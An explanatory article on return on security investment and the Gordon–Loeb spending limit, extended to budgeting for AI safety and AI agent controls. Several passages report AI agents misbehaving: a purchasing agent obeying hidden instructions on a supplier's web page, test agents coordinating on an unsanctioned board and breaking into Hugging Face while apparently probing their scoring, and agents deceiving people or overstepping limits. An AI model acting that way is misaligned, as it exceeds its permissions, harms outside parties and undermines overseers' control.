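# Return on security investment (ROSI) and the value of AI safety spending

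## How return on security investment is calculated

Return on security investment (ROSI) is a ratio that companies and public agencies use to judge their spending on computer security. It compares the yearly loss that a safeguard should prevent with the cost of the safeguard. The name comes from return on investment, the usual business measure of profit per dollar spent, but a safeguard brings in no profit. A virus scanner, for example, can at best reduce a firm's losses, and the firm can never be sure how much it would have lost without the scanner. Whoever sets the budget still has to estimate that amount. Spending on AI safety poses the same problem, although few people who write about it use the term ROSI.

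In *Security ROI*, the security writer Schneier (2008) explained the reasoning using a shop as an example. If the shop has a 10% chance of being robbed in any year, and a robbery costs $10,000, the owner loses an average of $1,000 a year. A measure that ended robberies would be worth up to $1,000 a year, and one that cut the chance by 40% would be worth up to $400. A measure that halved the chance would be worth buying at $300 but not at $700. Schneier disliked the word "return" because security is an expense that may pay for itself in avoided losses. His objection doesn't change the arithmetic, since he accepted that avoided losses improve a company's results.

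### Where the metric came from

The practice of comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss is older than computer security. In a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand held that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the harm. In *How Much Is Enough?*, the security researcher Kevin Soo Hoo cites the case as a reason for firms to collect figures on their own risks.

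The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (June 1974) set out a version of this calculation for federal computer centres. They were to estimate an "annual loss expectancy" for each threat and use it as a yardstick for spending. The example for power cuts listed four lengths of delay, from an hour to a day, with losses from $3,000 to $260,000. Multiplying each loss by its yearly probability and adding the results gave an expected loss of $38,860 a year. A safeguard qualified only if its annual cost was less than the reduction in expected loss it produced, which is equivalent to requiring a ROSI above zero.

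The Bureau did not claim that its estimates were precise. It first estimated losses from fraudulent changes to payment programs at $155,000 a year, then reconsidered its assumptions and suggested that $20,000 might be closer. It still thought the exercise was worthwhile because planners had to consider each threat in turn.

Five years later, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM. Analysts estimate an event's cost, between $10 and $100 million, and its frequency, between once in 300 years and 100 times a day, then look up the annual loss in a table. Both estimates are rounded to powers of ten, so costs of $110,000 and $145,000 are treated the same. The guideline also asked agencies to compare each safeguard's additional reduction in expected loss with its share of the total cost, since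 two safeguards often cover the same threat. According to Soo Hoo, annual loss expectancy never became an official standard, but many later models of computer risk treated it as one.

By 2001 the trade press was publishing the calculation in its modern form. Redmond Magazine's *Risky Business* (2001) taught readers to multiply the cost of a single loss by its yearly frequency. That October, Huaqiang Wei and colleagues at the University of Idaho presented a cost-benefit analysis of intrusion detection, the software that watches a network for break-ins. The phrase "return on security investment" was also in use, and *Secure Business Quarterly* devoted its last issue of 2001 to the subject.

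The paper now usually associated with the formula, *Return On Security Investment (ROSI) A Practical Quantitative Model*, came later. Sonnenreich, Albanese and Stout (2005) presented it at a workshop, and Sonnenreich and colleagues published a journal version in February 2006. It also circulated as an undated working paper from the security company SageSecure. The term and the underlying calculation already existed, and the paper added a usable procedure and an unusually frank account of how it goes wrong.

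### The formula and the virus scanner

ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines the terms:

- Single loss expectancy (SLE) is the estimated cost of one incident, including indirect costs. A stolen laptop may cost one organisation €2,000 to replace. Another, which keeps sensitive data on its laptops, may put the loss at €100,000 once it counts contracts and reputation.
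- Annual rate of occurrence (ARO) is the estimated number of such incidents per year, which may be a fraction. ENISA advises organisations to use their own records where they can. Six denial-of-service attacks on a website in five years give an ARO of 6/5.
- Annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is SLE multiplied by ARO, the average loss expected per year.
- The mitigation ratio is the share of that expected loss that the safeguard removes.

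The formula follows:

ROSI = (ALE × mitigation ratio − cost) / cost

At a ROSI of zero the safeguard just pays for itself. At 100%, each dollar spent prevents two dollars of loss.

In the example from Sonnenreich and colleagues, a company suffers four virus infections a year at $25,000 each, so its ALE is $100,000. A scanner that costs $25,000 a year would stop three of the four, a mitigation ratio of 75%, and so prevent $75,000 of loss. Subtracting the scanner's cost leaves $50,000, which is twice the cost, so the ROSI is 200%.

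They then used the same example to show a limitation of the formula. If three of the infections cost $5,000 each and the fourth costs $85,000, the total is still $100,000 and the average is still $25,000, so the formula gives the same 200%. But the company's actual return depends on which infection the scanner misses.

| Infection that gets through | Loss prevented | Net of the $25,000 cost | ROSI |
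|---|---|---|---|
| One of four equal infections ($25,000) | $75,000 | $50,000 | 200% |
| One of the three cheap ones ($5,000) | $95,000 | $70,000 | 280% |
| The expensive one ($85,000) | $15,000 | −$10,000 | −40% |

The 200% figure can still be right as an average. If the scanner is equally likely to miss any of the four, it misses a cheap one three times out of four, and the weighted average of 280% and −40% is 200%. No single year would return 200%, but the company's average return over many years would be about that.

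The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the scanner is equally likely to miss any virus. An infection may be expensive because the virus is new, and scanners are most likely to miss new viruses. If the scanner misses the expensive infection, it stops 75% of infections but prevents only 15% of the loss. The formula requires the share of loss prevented, but counting blocked viruses gives the share of incidents prevented. The two shares match only if incidents cost about the same or the scanner misses viruses at random.

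Soo Hoo also objected that ALE, as a single number, cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones, even though an organisation may be able to tolerate the first and not the second. This can give odd results. In the fire estimate in the 1974 National Bureau of Standards guidelines, the destruction of the whole facility adds about a third as much to the expected loss as a minor fire in the computer room. The minor fire has a 10% chance each year and adds $9,700. The destructive fire would cost nearly $6.7 million, but its chance is 1 in 2,000, so it adds $3,342.

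### Two defences of rough numbers

Sonnenreich and colleagues argued that an inaccurate score can still be useful if the firm produces it the same way every time, because consistent scores can rank products against each other.

This makes mathematical sense because the formula rearranges to ROSI = (ALE × mitigation ratio / cost) − 1. If a firm overstates its ALE threefold for every product it compares, the first term triples for all of them and their ranking stays the same. Shawn Butler of Carnegie Mellon University made the same observation in 2002 about a different security scoring method. In an interview for a magazine article on ROSI (Berinato, in *Calculated Risk*), Soo Hoo similarly complained that engineers would argue for days over whether a variable should be 0.6 or 0.55. Used as the virus scanner's mitigation ratio, those values give a ROSI of 140% and 120%, and the company buys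 it either way.

In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) call it "a dubious claim" that a consistent method ranks investments correctly even when its estimates are wrong. They point out that users of such models have to guess at inputs such as the likelihood of an attack with and without a given tool, and often cannot check their guesses. The ranking is reliable only if the errors are in the same direction and of the same proportion. A firm comparing a virus scanner with a lock for the server room may well overstate one threat and understate the other, in which case using the same method for both does not ensure a correct ranking.

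A company that ranks security products perfectly by ROSI still needs another basis for deciding how much to spend. If its ALE was overstated threefold, as in the earlier example, the true figure is $33,333. The scanner then prevents $25,000 of loss and costs $25,000, so its ROSI is zero, not 200%. The company would still know that the scanner beats its rivals, but not whether any of them is worth buying. Because ROSI is a ratio, it also favours cheap products. With the original $100,000 loss, a $5,000 filter that stopped a fifth of it would score 300% and leave the company $15,000 better off, while the scanner would score 200% and leave it $50,000 better off.

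Their second defence is to count lost working time. Major breaches are rare and hard to price, but employees lose time to security problems every day, and a firm can ask them how much. If 1,000 employees each lose 44 hours a year, or twelve minutes on each of 220 working days, the annual loss at $20 an hour is $880,000. A product that won back a tenth of that time would be worth up to $88,000 a year, and the firm could estimate this without guessing the chance of a major breach.

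Counting only working time is a cautious test for a product that saves time, because any protection against a serious breach is an additional benefit. It does assume that people spend the recovered minutes working. The method is less suitable for safeguards that take up time. Suppose an extra login check takes each of the 1,000 employees one minute a day, which adds up to about $73,000 of working time a year. If the check's only benefit is to make a ruinous breach less likely, the calculation includes the $73,000 and no benefit. By this method, the firm should reject the check however bad the breach would be. Leaving out rare disasters makes the return measurable, but many safeguards exist to protect against them.

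### How organisations use it now

ENISA wrote its guide for computer emergency response teams, which handle attacks on an organisation's or a country's networks and often have to justify their budgets. In the guide's example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year, each costing €15,000. Anti-virus software that costs €25,000 a year blocks 80% of them, for a return of 140%. Much of the rest of the guide covers reasons to doubt such figures. Companies are reluctant to report incidents, so outside statistics are poor, and anyone can adjust the inputs to get the answer they want.

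ENISA reprints an example from Schneier to show how easily different estimates change the result. An embarrassing incident would cost a company $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, which justifies spending $2,000 to prevent it. If the finance chief thinks the damage would be $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor finds a web page that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, the budget grows tenfold. ENISA advises treating the results as guidelines, and Schneier recommends using the vendor's framework with one's own numbers.

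Gelbstein (2015), writing for the professional association ISACA in *Return on Security Investment*, said that managers frequently ask for the figure and that finance staff will want to know what the cost includes, how long the product will last and when the benefits begin. He thought any benefit without a named owner in the organisation would damage the presenter's credibility, and suggested that the proposer ask whether the calculation was better than a horoscope. The calculation may also matter less to decisions than its prominence suggests. Iannacone and Bridges cite user studies from around 2006 in which many large organisations used such models mainly to support what they already believed.

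The most developed recent treatment is *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for expressing cyber risk in money. The paper keeps the formula but lists what it omits. The formula leaves out the uncertainty of the threats and the smaller benefit of each further dollar, and it counts money saved in three years as equal to money spent today. The paper adds an upper limit on spending from the Gordon–Loeb model, about 37% of the expected loss, and recommends discounting future savings at the rate of return the organisation requires on its other projects.

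An investment with a positive ROSI can lose money once its costs and savings are discounted. Stogner and Voicu describe a hypothetical consulting firm with an ALE of $500,000 that is considering an email filter. The filter would prevent 80% of the loss, or $400,000 a year, and cost $1 million over three years, $700,000 of it up front. ROSI over the three years is 20%, but at a discount rate of 15% the project loses about $15,000 in present value, because the firm pays most of the cost at the start while the savings are spread over three years.

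Their other main example, a bank, shows how easily even experts can misapply the simple formula. The bank has an ALE of $850,000 and the same $1 million cost, and its filter prevents two thirds of the loss. Over three years that gives a ROSI of 70%, and the project is still worth more than it costs after discounting. But for the first year alone, Stogner and Voicu report 21%, because they leave out the mitigation ratio and so treat the filter as if it stopped every attack. Including the ratio gives a first-year ROSI of about −19%.

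Stogner and Voicu still think ROSI is good enough for a quick yes or no on a small purchase, for a project that takes less than a year to put in place, or for one that pays for itself within one to two years. A $25,000 virus scanner would qualify.

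## The Gordon–Loeb limit on spending, for company data and for AI agents

The company in the earlier example could only buy the virus scanner at a fixed price or go without it. Most security budgets are adjustable, since a firm can hire another analyst or check its logs more often, but each addition usually achieves less than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much such a firm should spend. Its best-known result is the 37% limit that Stogner and Voicu add to ROSI, and writers on AI have begun to use it.

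The Gordon–Loeb model describes a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period. It has four parts:

- L is the potential loss: the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one.
- v is the vulnerability: the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the breach probability function: the chance that an attempt succeeds once the firm has spent z.

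Without extra spending the expected loss is vL, the counterpart of ALE. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. If any spending is worthwhile, the net benefit is then largest where

−S_z(z, v) · L = 1

S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. It is negative, so the condition has a minus sign. The condition means that the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss.

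### The highest ROSI and the best budget

Suppose a company's expected loss is $1 million before any spending, and its breach probability function is S = v/(αz + 1), with α = 4 per million dollars. If it spends z million dollars, its expected loss falls to 1/(4z + 1) million dollars. The condition becomes 4/(4z + 1)² = 1, which gives z = 0.25. The company should spend $250,000, which halves its expected loss and gives a ROSI of 100%.

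| Spending | Expected loss left | Loss prevented | Net gain | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $833,000 | $167,000 | $117,000 | 233% |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | 100% |
| $500,000 | $333,000 | $667,000 | $167,000 | 33% |
| $750,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | $0 | 0% |

As with the cheap filter earlier, ROSI is highest for the smallest outlay, here because the first dollar prevents the most loss. Stopping at $50,000 to keep ROSI high would give up more than half of the available gain. A manager who approves any budget with a positive ROSI can spend almost $750,000, by which point the gain has disappeared. ROSI leads to the right budget only if the company calculates it separately for each addition. Going from $250,000 to $500,000 prevents another $167,000 of loss, a ROSI of −33% on the added money, so the company should stop at $250,000.

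### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb solved the model for two families of breach probability functions:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

The constants α and β measure how effectively money reduces the risk. In both families, the optimal z is always below vL/e (e ≈ 2.718), or roughly 37% of the expected loss.

The 37% is a ceiling, and the best budget is often well below it. When β is 1, as in the worked example, the best budget is at most 25% of the expected loss, and it reaches 25% only when αvL equals 4, which is also the example's value. If the same company's expected loss were $500,000, it should spend about $104,000, or 21%. If the loss were $4 million, it should spend $750,000, or 19%. If the loss were below $250,000, it should spend nothing, since even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

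A larger expected loss doesn't always justify a larger budget either. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, describe an imaginary appliance maker that budgets in steps of $1 million. It has two databases worth $100 million each, one with a 20% chance of a breach and the other with an 80% chance. Gordon and his coauthors assume that spending reduces risk faster on the weaker database. The firm spends $4 million on the safer one, where the expected loss starts at $20 million, and $3 million on the weaker one, where it starts at $80 million. That $3 million cuts the weaker database's expected loss to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would cost more than it saved.

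### What the limit depends on

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions. It doesn't, but Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that it holds when the function is log-convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. According to Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Baryshnikov proved the same result independently.

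To prove the limit, let z be the optimal spending and R the expected loss that remains. The last dollar spent prevented one dollar of loss, or 1/R of what remained. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the original loss must have been at least R·e^(z/R). Spending is therefore at most (z/R)·e^(−z/R) of the original loss, a fraction that never exceeds 1/e.

Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for a firm that layers independent protections. If a filter stops half of all attacks and a second, unrelated filter stops half of the rest, each cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion. Lelarge shows that a firm choosing the best combination for its budget gets a log-convex curve if it can also buy fractions of a protection.

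The assumption fails for a threat that enough money would eliminate. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, which falls to zero once the firm has spent b. Each additional dollar still removes less risk than the last, but it removes a growing share of the remaining risk. Willemson adapted this function to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and found optimal budgets of up to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical requirement about smoothness, the optimal budget could be arbitrarily close to 100%. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken. Those depart further from the original model and include safeguards whose returns rise before they fall.

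As an extreme example, suppose a safeguard does nothing until the company has spent $900,000, then removes $1 million of expected loss. The right budget is $900,000, which is 90% of the expected loss and leaves the company $100,000 better off. A company that followed the 37% limit would either buy nothing or spend $370,000 for no benefit.

An attacker's decisions can produce a similar threshold even when the safeguard improves smoothly. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker sees how good the defences are and decides how many attempts to pay for. In one example, the potential loss is 10 units, the attacker's prize is the same, each attempt costs 1 unit and the starting vulnerability is 75%. If the units are millions of dollars, the defender's best budget is $6.9 million, which brings the chance of success per attempt below 10% and makes the attacker give up. Without that spending, the defender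 would expect to lose about $9.3 million to repeated attempts. The Gordon–Loeb calculation, which allows for only one attempt, would suggest spending $1.7 million. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also includes a point at which the attacker is deterred, which the defender reaches by paying for faster discovery and repair.

### Does AI safety research pay off gradually?

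Some AI safety spending probably does reduce losses along a smooth curve like Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that pay to make a language model less likely to produce toxic text or give unqualified advice. The cost of such errors falls as b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data. Tsoy takes this curve from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a language model's training data and its error rate, and notes that it has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. This gives some support for a smooth curve when the problem is everyday errors and the remedy is more data, but Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

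Research on containing a capable AI system could have the same all-or-nothing payoff as the $900,000 safeguard. If a system searches for ways out of its test environment, closing nine exits out of ten may achieve very little. A method for detecting deception might be useless until it is reliable enough for a developer to act on. These are guesses about the shape of the curve, and the budget depends heavily on that shape. Research can also fail. If the $900,000 had only an even chance of producing a working safeguard, it would prevent $500,000 of loss on average and wouldn't be worth spending. The chance of success would have to exceed 90%. An all-or-nothing payoff therefore removes the 37% ceiling but doesn't by itself justify a large budget.

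Research also tends to work through other safeguards, so its own contribution is hard to isolate. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about information on attackers' methods, which stops no breach on its own but makes firewalls and analysts more effective. The paper therefore does not use the Gordon–Loeb model, which it describes as suited to independent controls.

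### The rule applied to AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, October 2026) applied the 37% rule to controls on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. Its main example is a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were for the maximum amount, the company would overpay by about 333,000 rupees.

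The book advises companies to estimate the expected harm from all of an agent's actions and spend no more than a third of that amount on controls such as human review, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agent did. It describes a programme that spends more as "over-insuring".

That conclusion is too strong because Gordon and Loeb derived their limit for a firm that already has basic security and is deciding how much to add. A company deploying its first agents may have to build a logging system before any other control works. In the worked example, suppose the $250,000 of controls also required a $200,000 logging system. The best total budget would then be $450,000, or 45% of the expected loss, and the company would still be $50,000 better off. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the percentage.

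Recommended spending also exceeds the limit in the book's own model of human review. In that model, a company decides what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed, and the harm from each unreviewed action grows with that share because errors build on one another. For a medium-stakes agent, Darapaneni and colleagues set the basic harm per unreviewed action at 0.8 times the cost of a review and find that the company should review about 92% of actions. If a review costs $1, the expected harm without reviews is $2 per action, and the recommended reviews cost 92 cents per action, or 46% of that harm. Cutting spending to a third of the $2, or 67 cents, would save 25 cents per action on reviews but add about 32 cents of harm.

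The limit fails here, as in Willemson's counterexample, because a finite sum brings the harm to zero. This happens because the model assumes that reviewers catch every error. Real reviewers miss some, which could make the last reviews less valuable. Darapaneni and colleagues say that no one has estimated the quantities in their model for a working agent, so neither the 46% nor the one-third limit is a measured figure.

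Their warning against elaborate review of low-stakes actions follows from the condition that the last dollar spent should prevent a dollar of loss, and doesn't need the 37% rule. They are also right that a company with no record of what its agents did can't tell what its controls are worth.

Agents also differ from customer lists because a company sets their permissions, so it can reduce the potential loss, which Gordon and Loeb take as given. One of the book's exercises cuts the purchasing agent's limit to 10,000 rupees and makes the review daily. If the agent places about two orders a day, the most it could overpay before someone noticed would fall from 333,000 rupees to about 3,300. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, so many companies could reduce their expected loss by removing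 the excess before buying any new protection.

In Choi's model, a company chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defence. More capable systems cause more damage when they fail, because companies give them more authority. For a given level of use, Choi's breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, so the best defence budget never exceeds 25% of the undefended loss. But the company may also respond to the risk by using less AI. If Choi's measures of loss severity and organisational readiness are both 2, doubling the AI's capability from 1 to 2 would raise the ideal level of use from 3 to 4 without security risk, but lowers it from 1.17 to 1 with that risk. Better access controls stop damage from rising with capability, so more capable AI leads to more use again.

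### Losses that fall on other people

So far the company has counted only its own losses. The purchasing agent also takes business from the rival supplier, and workers could be injured if it buys the wrong safety equipment. These are external losses, so a company that wants only to maximise its profit has no reason to spend money preventing them.

In the example of the company with $1 million of expected loss, outsiders might stand to lose another $9 million. The curve is the same, but the total expected loss is then $10/(4z + 1) million, and the best budget for everyone together is about $1.33 million. That is more than the company's own expected loss, so the spending would have a negative ROSI if the company counted only its own losses. If the company spends the $250,000 that is best for itself, the total expected loss is $5 million, of which outsiders bear $4.5 million. Spending another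 $1.08 million would prevent about $3.4 million of that loss.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe an extension of the model that covers this case by replacing the private loss with the total loss to society. The ceiling in the example is still 37%, but of $10 million, which gives $3.7 million. A company that counts only its own losses gets a limit of $370,000, a tenth of the right one. A company would therefore have to decide whose losses to count before using the one-third rule for AI agents. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss harm to outsiders at length, but their spending rule doesn't specify whether to include it.

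The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called the result "rational underinvestment", meaning that each firm spends the amount that is best for itself, which is too little for the country. Lelarge reached a similar conclusion about computer networks, where a user who installs protection also makes everyone else safer. Tsoy models the problem within the AI industry, where a developer may spend too little on making its AI model safe because the companies that buy access to it keep part of the benefit. Legal minimum standards raise safety spending in Tsoy's analysis, although strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

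Fines and lawsuits can correct the shortfall by making the company pay for other people's losses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers.

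A fine of that size would barely change the worked example. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million and outsiders $90 million. Even if the state fined it $1 million for every breach, its expected loss would rise by only $100,000, and its best budget would rise from $250,000 to about $274,000. The penalty would have to equal the outsiders' full $90 million loss to raise the best budget to $1.33 million.

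Lawsuits can come closer, because damages can grow with the harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. How a developer responds to such a case depends on how much it expects to pay in the next one. If the company in the example expected to pay half of the outsiders' losses, its best budget would be about $923,000, which would close more than 60% of the gap. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, however strict the law.

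## Why the calculation fails for rare or unrecorded losses

All the budgets so far started from a known expected loss, such as the company's $1 million. A firm can estimate that figure for virus infections because they happen several times a year and it has invoices for the costs. It has much less evidence for a disaster it has never suffered, and nobody has yet suffered the worst outcomes that people fear from AI.

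### An average can hide ruin

A firm that suffers a thousand $1,000 losses a year has an ALE of $1 million. So does a firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion. Soo Hoo raised the problem that ROSI treats these risks as equal, although only the $1 billion loss could end the firm.

Banks often deal with this by calculating value at risk, the loss that a firm expects to stay below in, say, 99% of years. That figure is about $1.07 million for the small losses, if they occur independently, and zero for the billion-dollar loss, which does not happen in 99.9% of years. By this measure, the ruinous risk appears safer. Averaging the losses in the worst 1% of years works better, giving $1.08 million for the small losses and $100 million for the ruinous one, but the firm still has to know that the ruinous loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year.

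Firms can insure against rare, ruinous losses. An insurer that covers a thousand firms, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss in a given year, expects one claim a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five claims in a year is below one in a thousand, so the average is a reasonable guide for the insurer. Each firm pays a premium somewhat above $1 million and no longer faces ruin from such a loss.

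That reply is weaker for AI because copies of one model can fail together. If all thousand firms use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, the insurer's average yearly claims are still $1 billion, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing $1 trillion in claims. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit many organisations at once, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*).

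AI agents can also coordinate. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An insurer that had priced those agents as 700 separate risks would have badly misjudged the risk. If a catastrophe affects everyone, there is no outside party to share the loss.

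### Short records and rare events

For an event that has never happened, a firm's own records give an ARO of zero. But if the true rate were 0.15 a year, the firm would still have a 5% chance of going twenty years without an incident. After twenty such years, it can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.15. If an incident would cost $10 million, the firm's ALE could be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without an incident.

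Firms with too few records of their own can pool them, since 150 similar firms observed for twenty years provide 3,000 years of experience. They can also extrapolate from smaller events, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Henderson and colleagues tried this with cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations, then fitted a curve to the number of victims. They estimated that an event a hundred times larger than the largest in the data, the 2023 MOVEit data theft, would happen once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion. When they refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years, three times the estimate.

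AI developers can now count small incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

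Analysts can use these records to make a rough estimate of the rate of break-ins by agents under test, so the objection is weaker for such incidents than it was a year ago. No catastrophe has been recorded yet, but the record covers only a few years of experience with models that keep changing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

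Extrapolating from the break-ins to a catastrophe is valid only if the same process produces both. Henderson and colleagues had some evidence for this in their own field, because their data included four known billion-dollar events and all four ranked among the ten largest. There is no large AI event to check against. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, and it isn't clear that a larger version of that behaviour would be an attempt to seize power. It is also unclear whether to count the attack as one incident or 700.

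### Averages that may never settle

Losses are heavy-tailed when their average depends mostly on a few very large events. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the chance of a data breach losing at least V personal records falls as 1/V^b, with b = 0.7 ± 0.1. A breach ten times larger is then only about five times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to the average as the one before. If this pattern continued without limit, the average would be infinite.

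Any real sample has a finite average, but under this pattern the average keeps rising as more breaches are recorded, because a larger sample is likely to include a larger extreme breach. With b at 0.7, a hundred times as many breaches would typically give an average about seven times higher. Henderson and colleagues' curve implies a similar exponent, 0.74, although they counted victim organisations. Neither exponent describes losses in dollars, and the cost per record may fall in very large breaches.

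The number of records in existence caps the size of a breach, which makes the average breach size finite but not stable. With Maillart and Sornette's exponent, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the average. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) put the largest possible breach in the tens of billions of records. It also found that hacks since 2014 fitted a capped power law and a lognormal curve, which has a finite average even without a cap, equally well.

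The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some disasters no one knows where to put the cap. He assumes that growth in consumption follows an ordinary bell curve of unknown width, which people must estimate from a finite number of observations. Because the true width might be larger than their estimate, their forecast has a heavier tail than the bell curve, however many observations they collect.

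Weitzman also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected benefit of saving for the future is infinite. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

Getting a finite answer requires assuming a minimum level of consumption, which amounts to putting a value on the survival of civilisation. In Weitzman's example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth 100 times consumption per person, roughly the ratio Weitzman uses for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about six comparable dangers, but thought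 climate change was the most worrying.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail alone is not enough to produce this result. In a simplified version of the theorem, the expected benefit is infinite only if a standard measure of risk aversion is at least one plus the tail exponent. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people normally show.

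Nordhaus also thought the theorem's assumptions led to absurd choices. Under them, humanity would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that if the result changes so much with the choice of formula, then Nordhaus's own moderate recommendations also depend on a choice that the evidence doesn't settle.

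Weitzman seems right about the sensitivity, and the tail can matter even when the average is finite. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the upper range of possible warming, even without heavy tails or events with a probability of 1% or less. The problem is worse for AI than for data breaches, where the number of records limits the loss. Nordhaus could use ice cores to cap the estimate of warming and national accounts to study economic collapse. There are no comparable data on losing control of an AI system, and the national accounts cover only countries that still had neighbours to trade with when their economies collapsed.

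Nordhaus's most useful point for ROSI is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If no available measure could stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids have no bearing on how much to spend on defense. Likewise, a huge expected loss from AI is no reason to fund research that wouldn't reduce it.

### Loss figures that depend on a few answers

Even common losses can be hard to price. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) examined the surveys behind many estimates of the cost of cybercrime. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. The US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from its 2006 survey of identity theft, which had about 5,000 respondents. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the total and tripled it. A threefold error also eliminated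 the virus scanner's return in the earlier example.

Errors in reported losses raise the average instead of cancelling out, because no one can report a loss below zero but there is no upper limit on exaggeration. This is made worse by losses being concentrated among a few people. A 2007 survey of phishing by the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a representative sample contains very few of the people with the largest losses.

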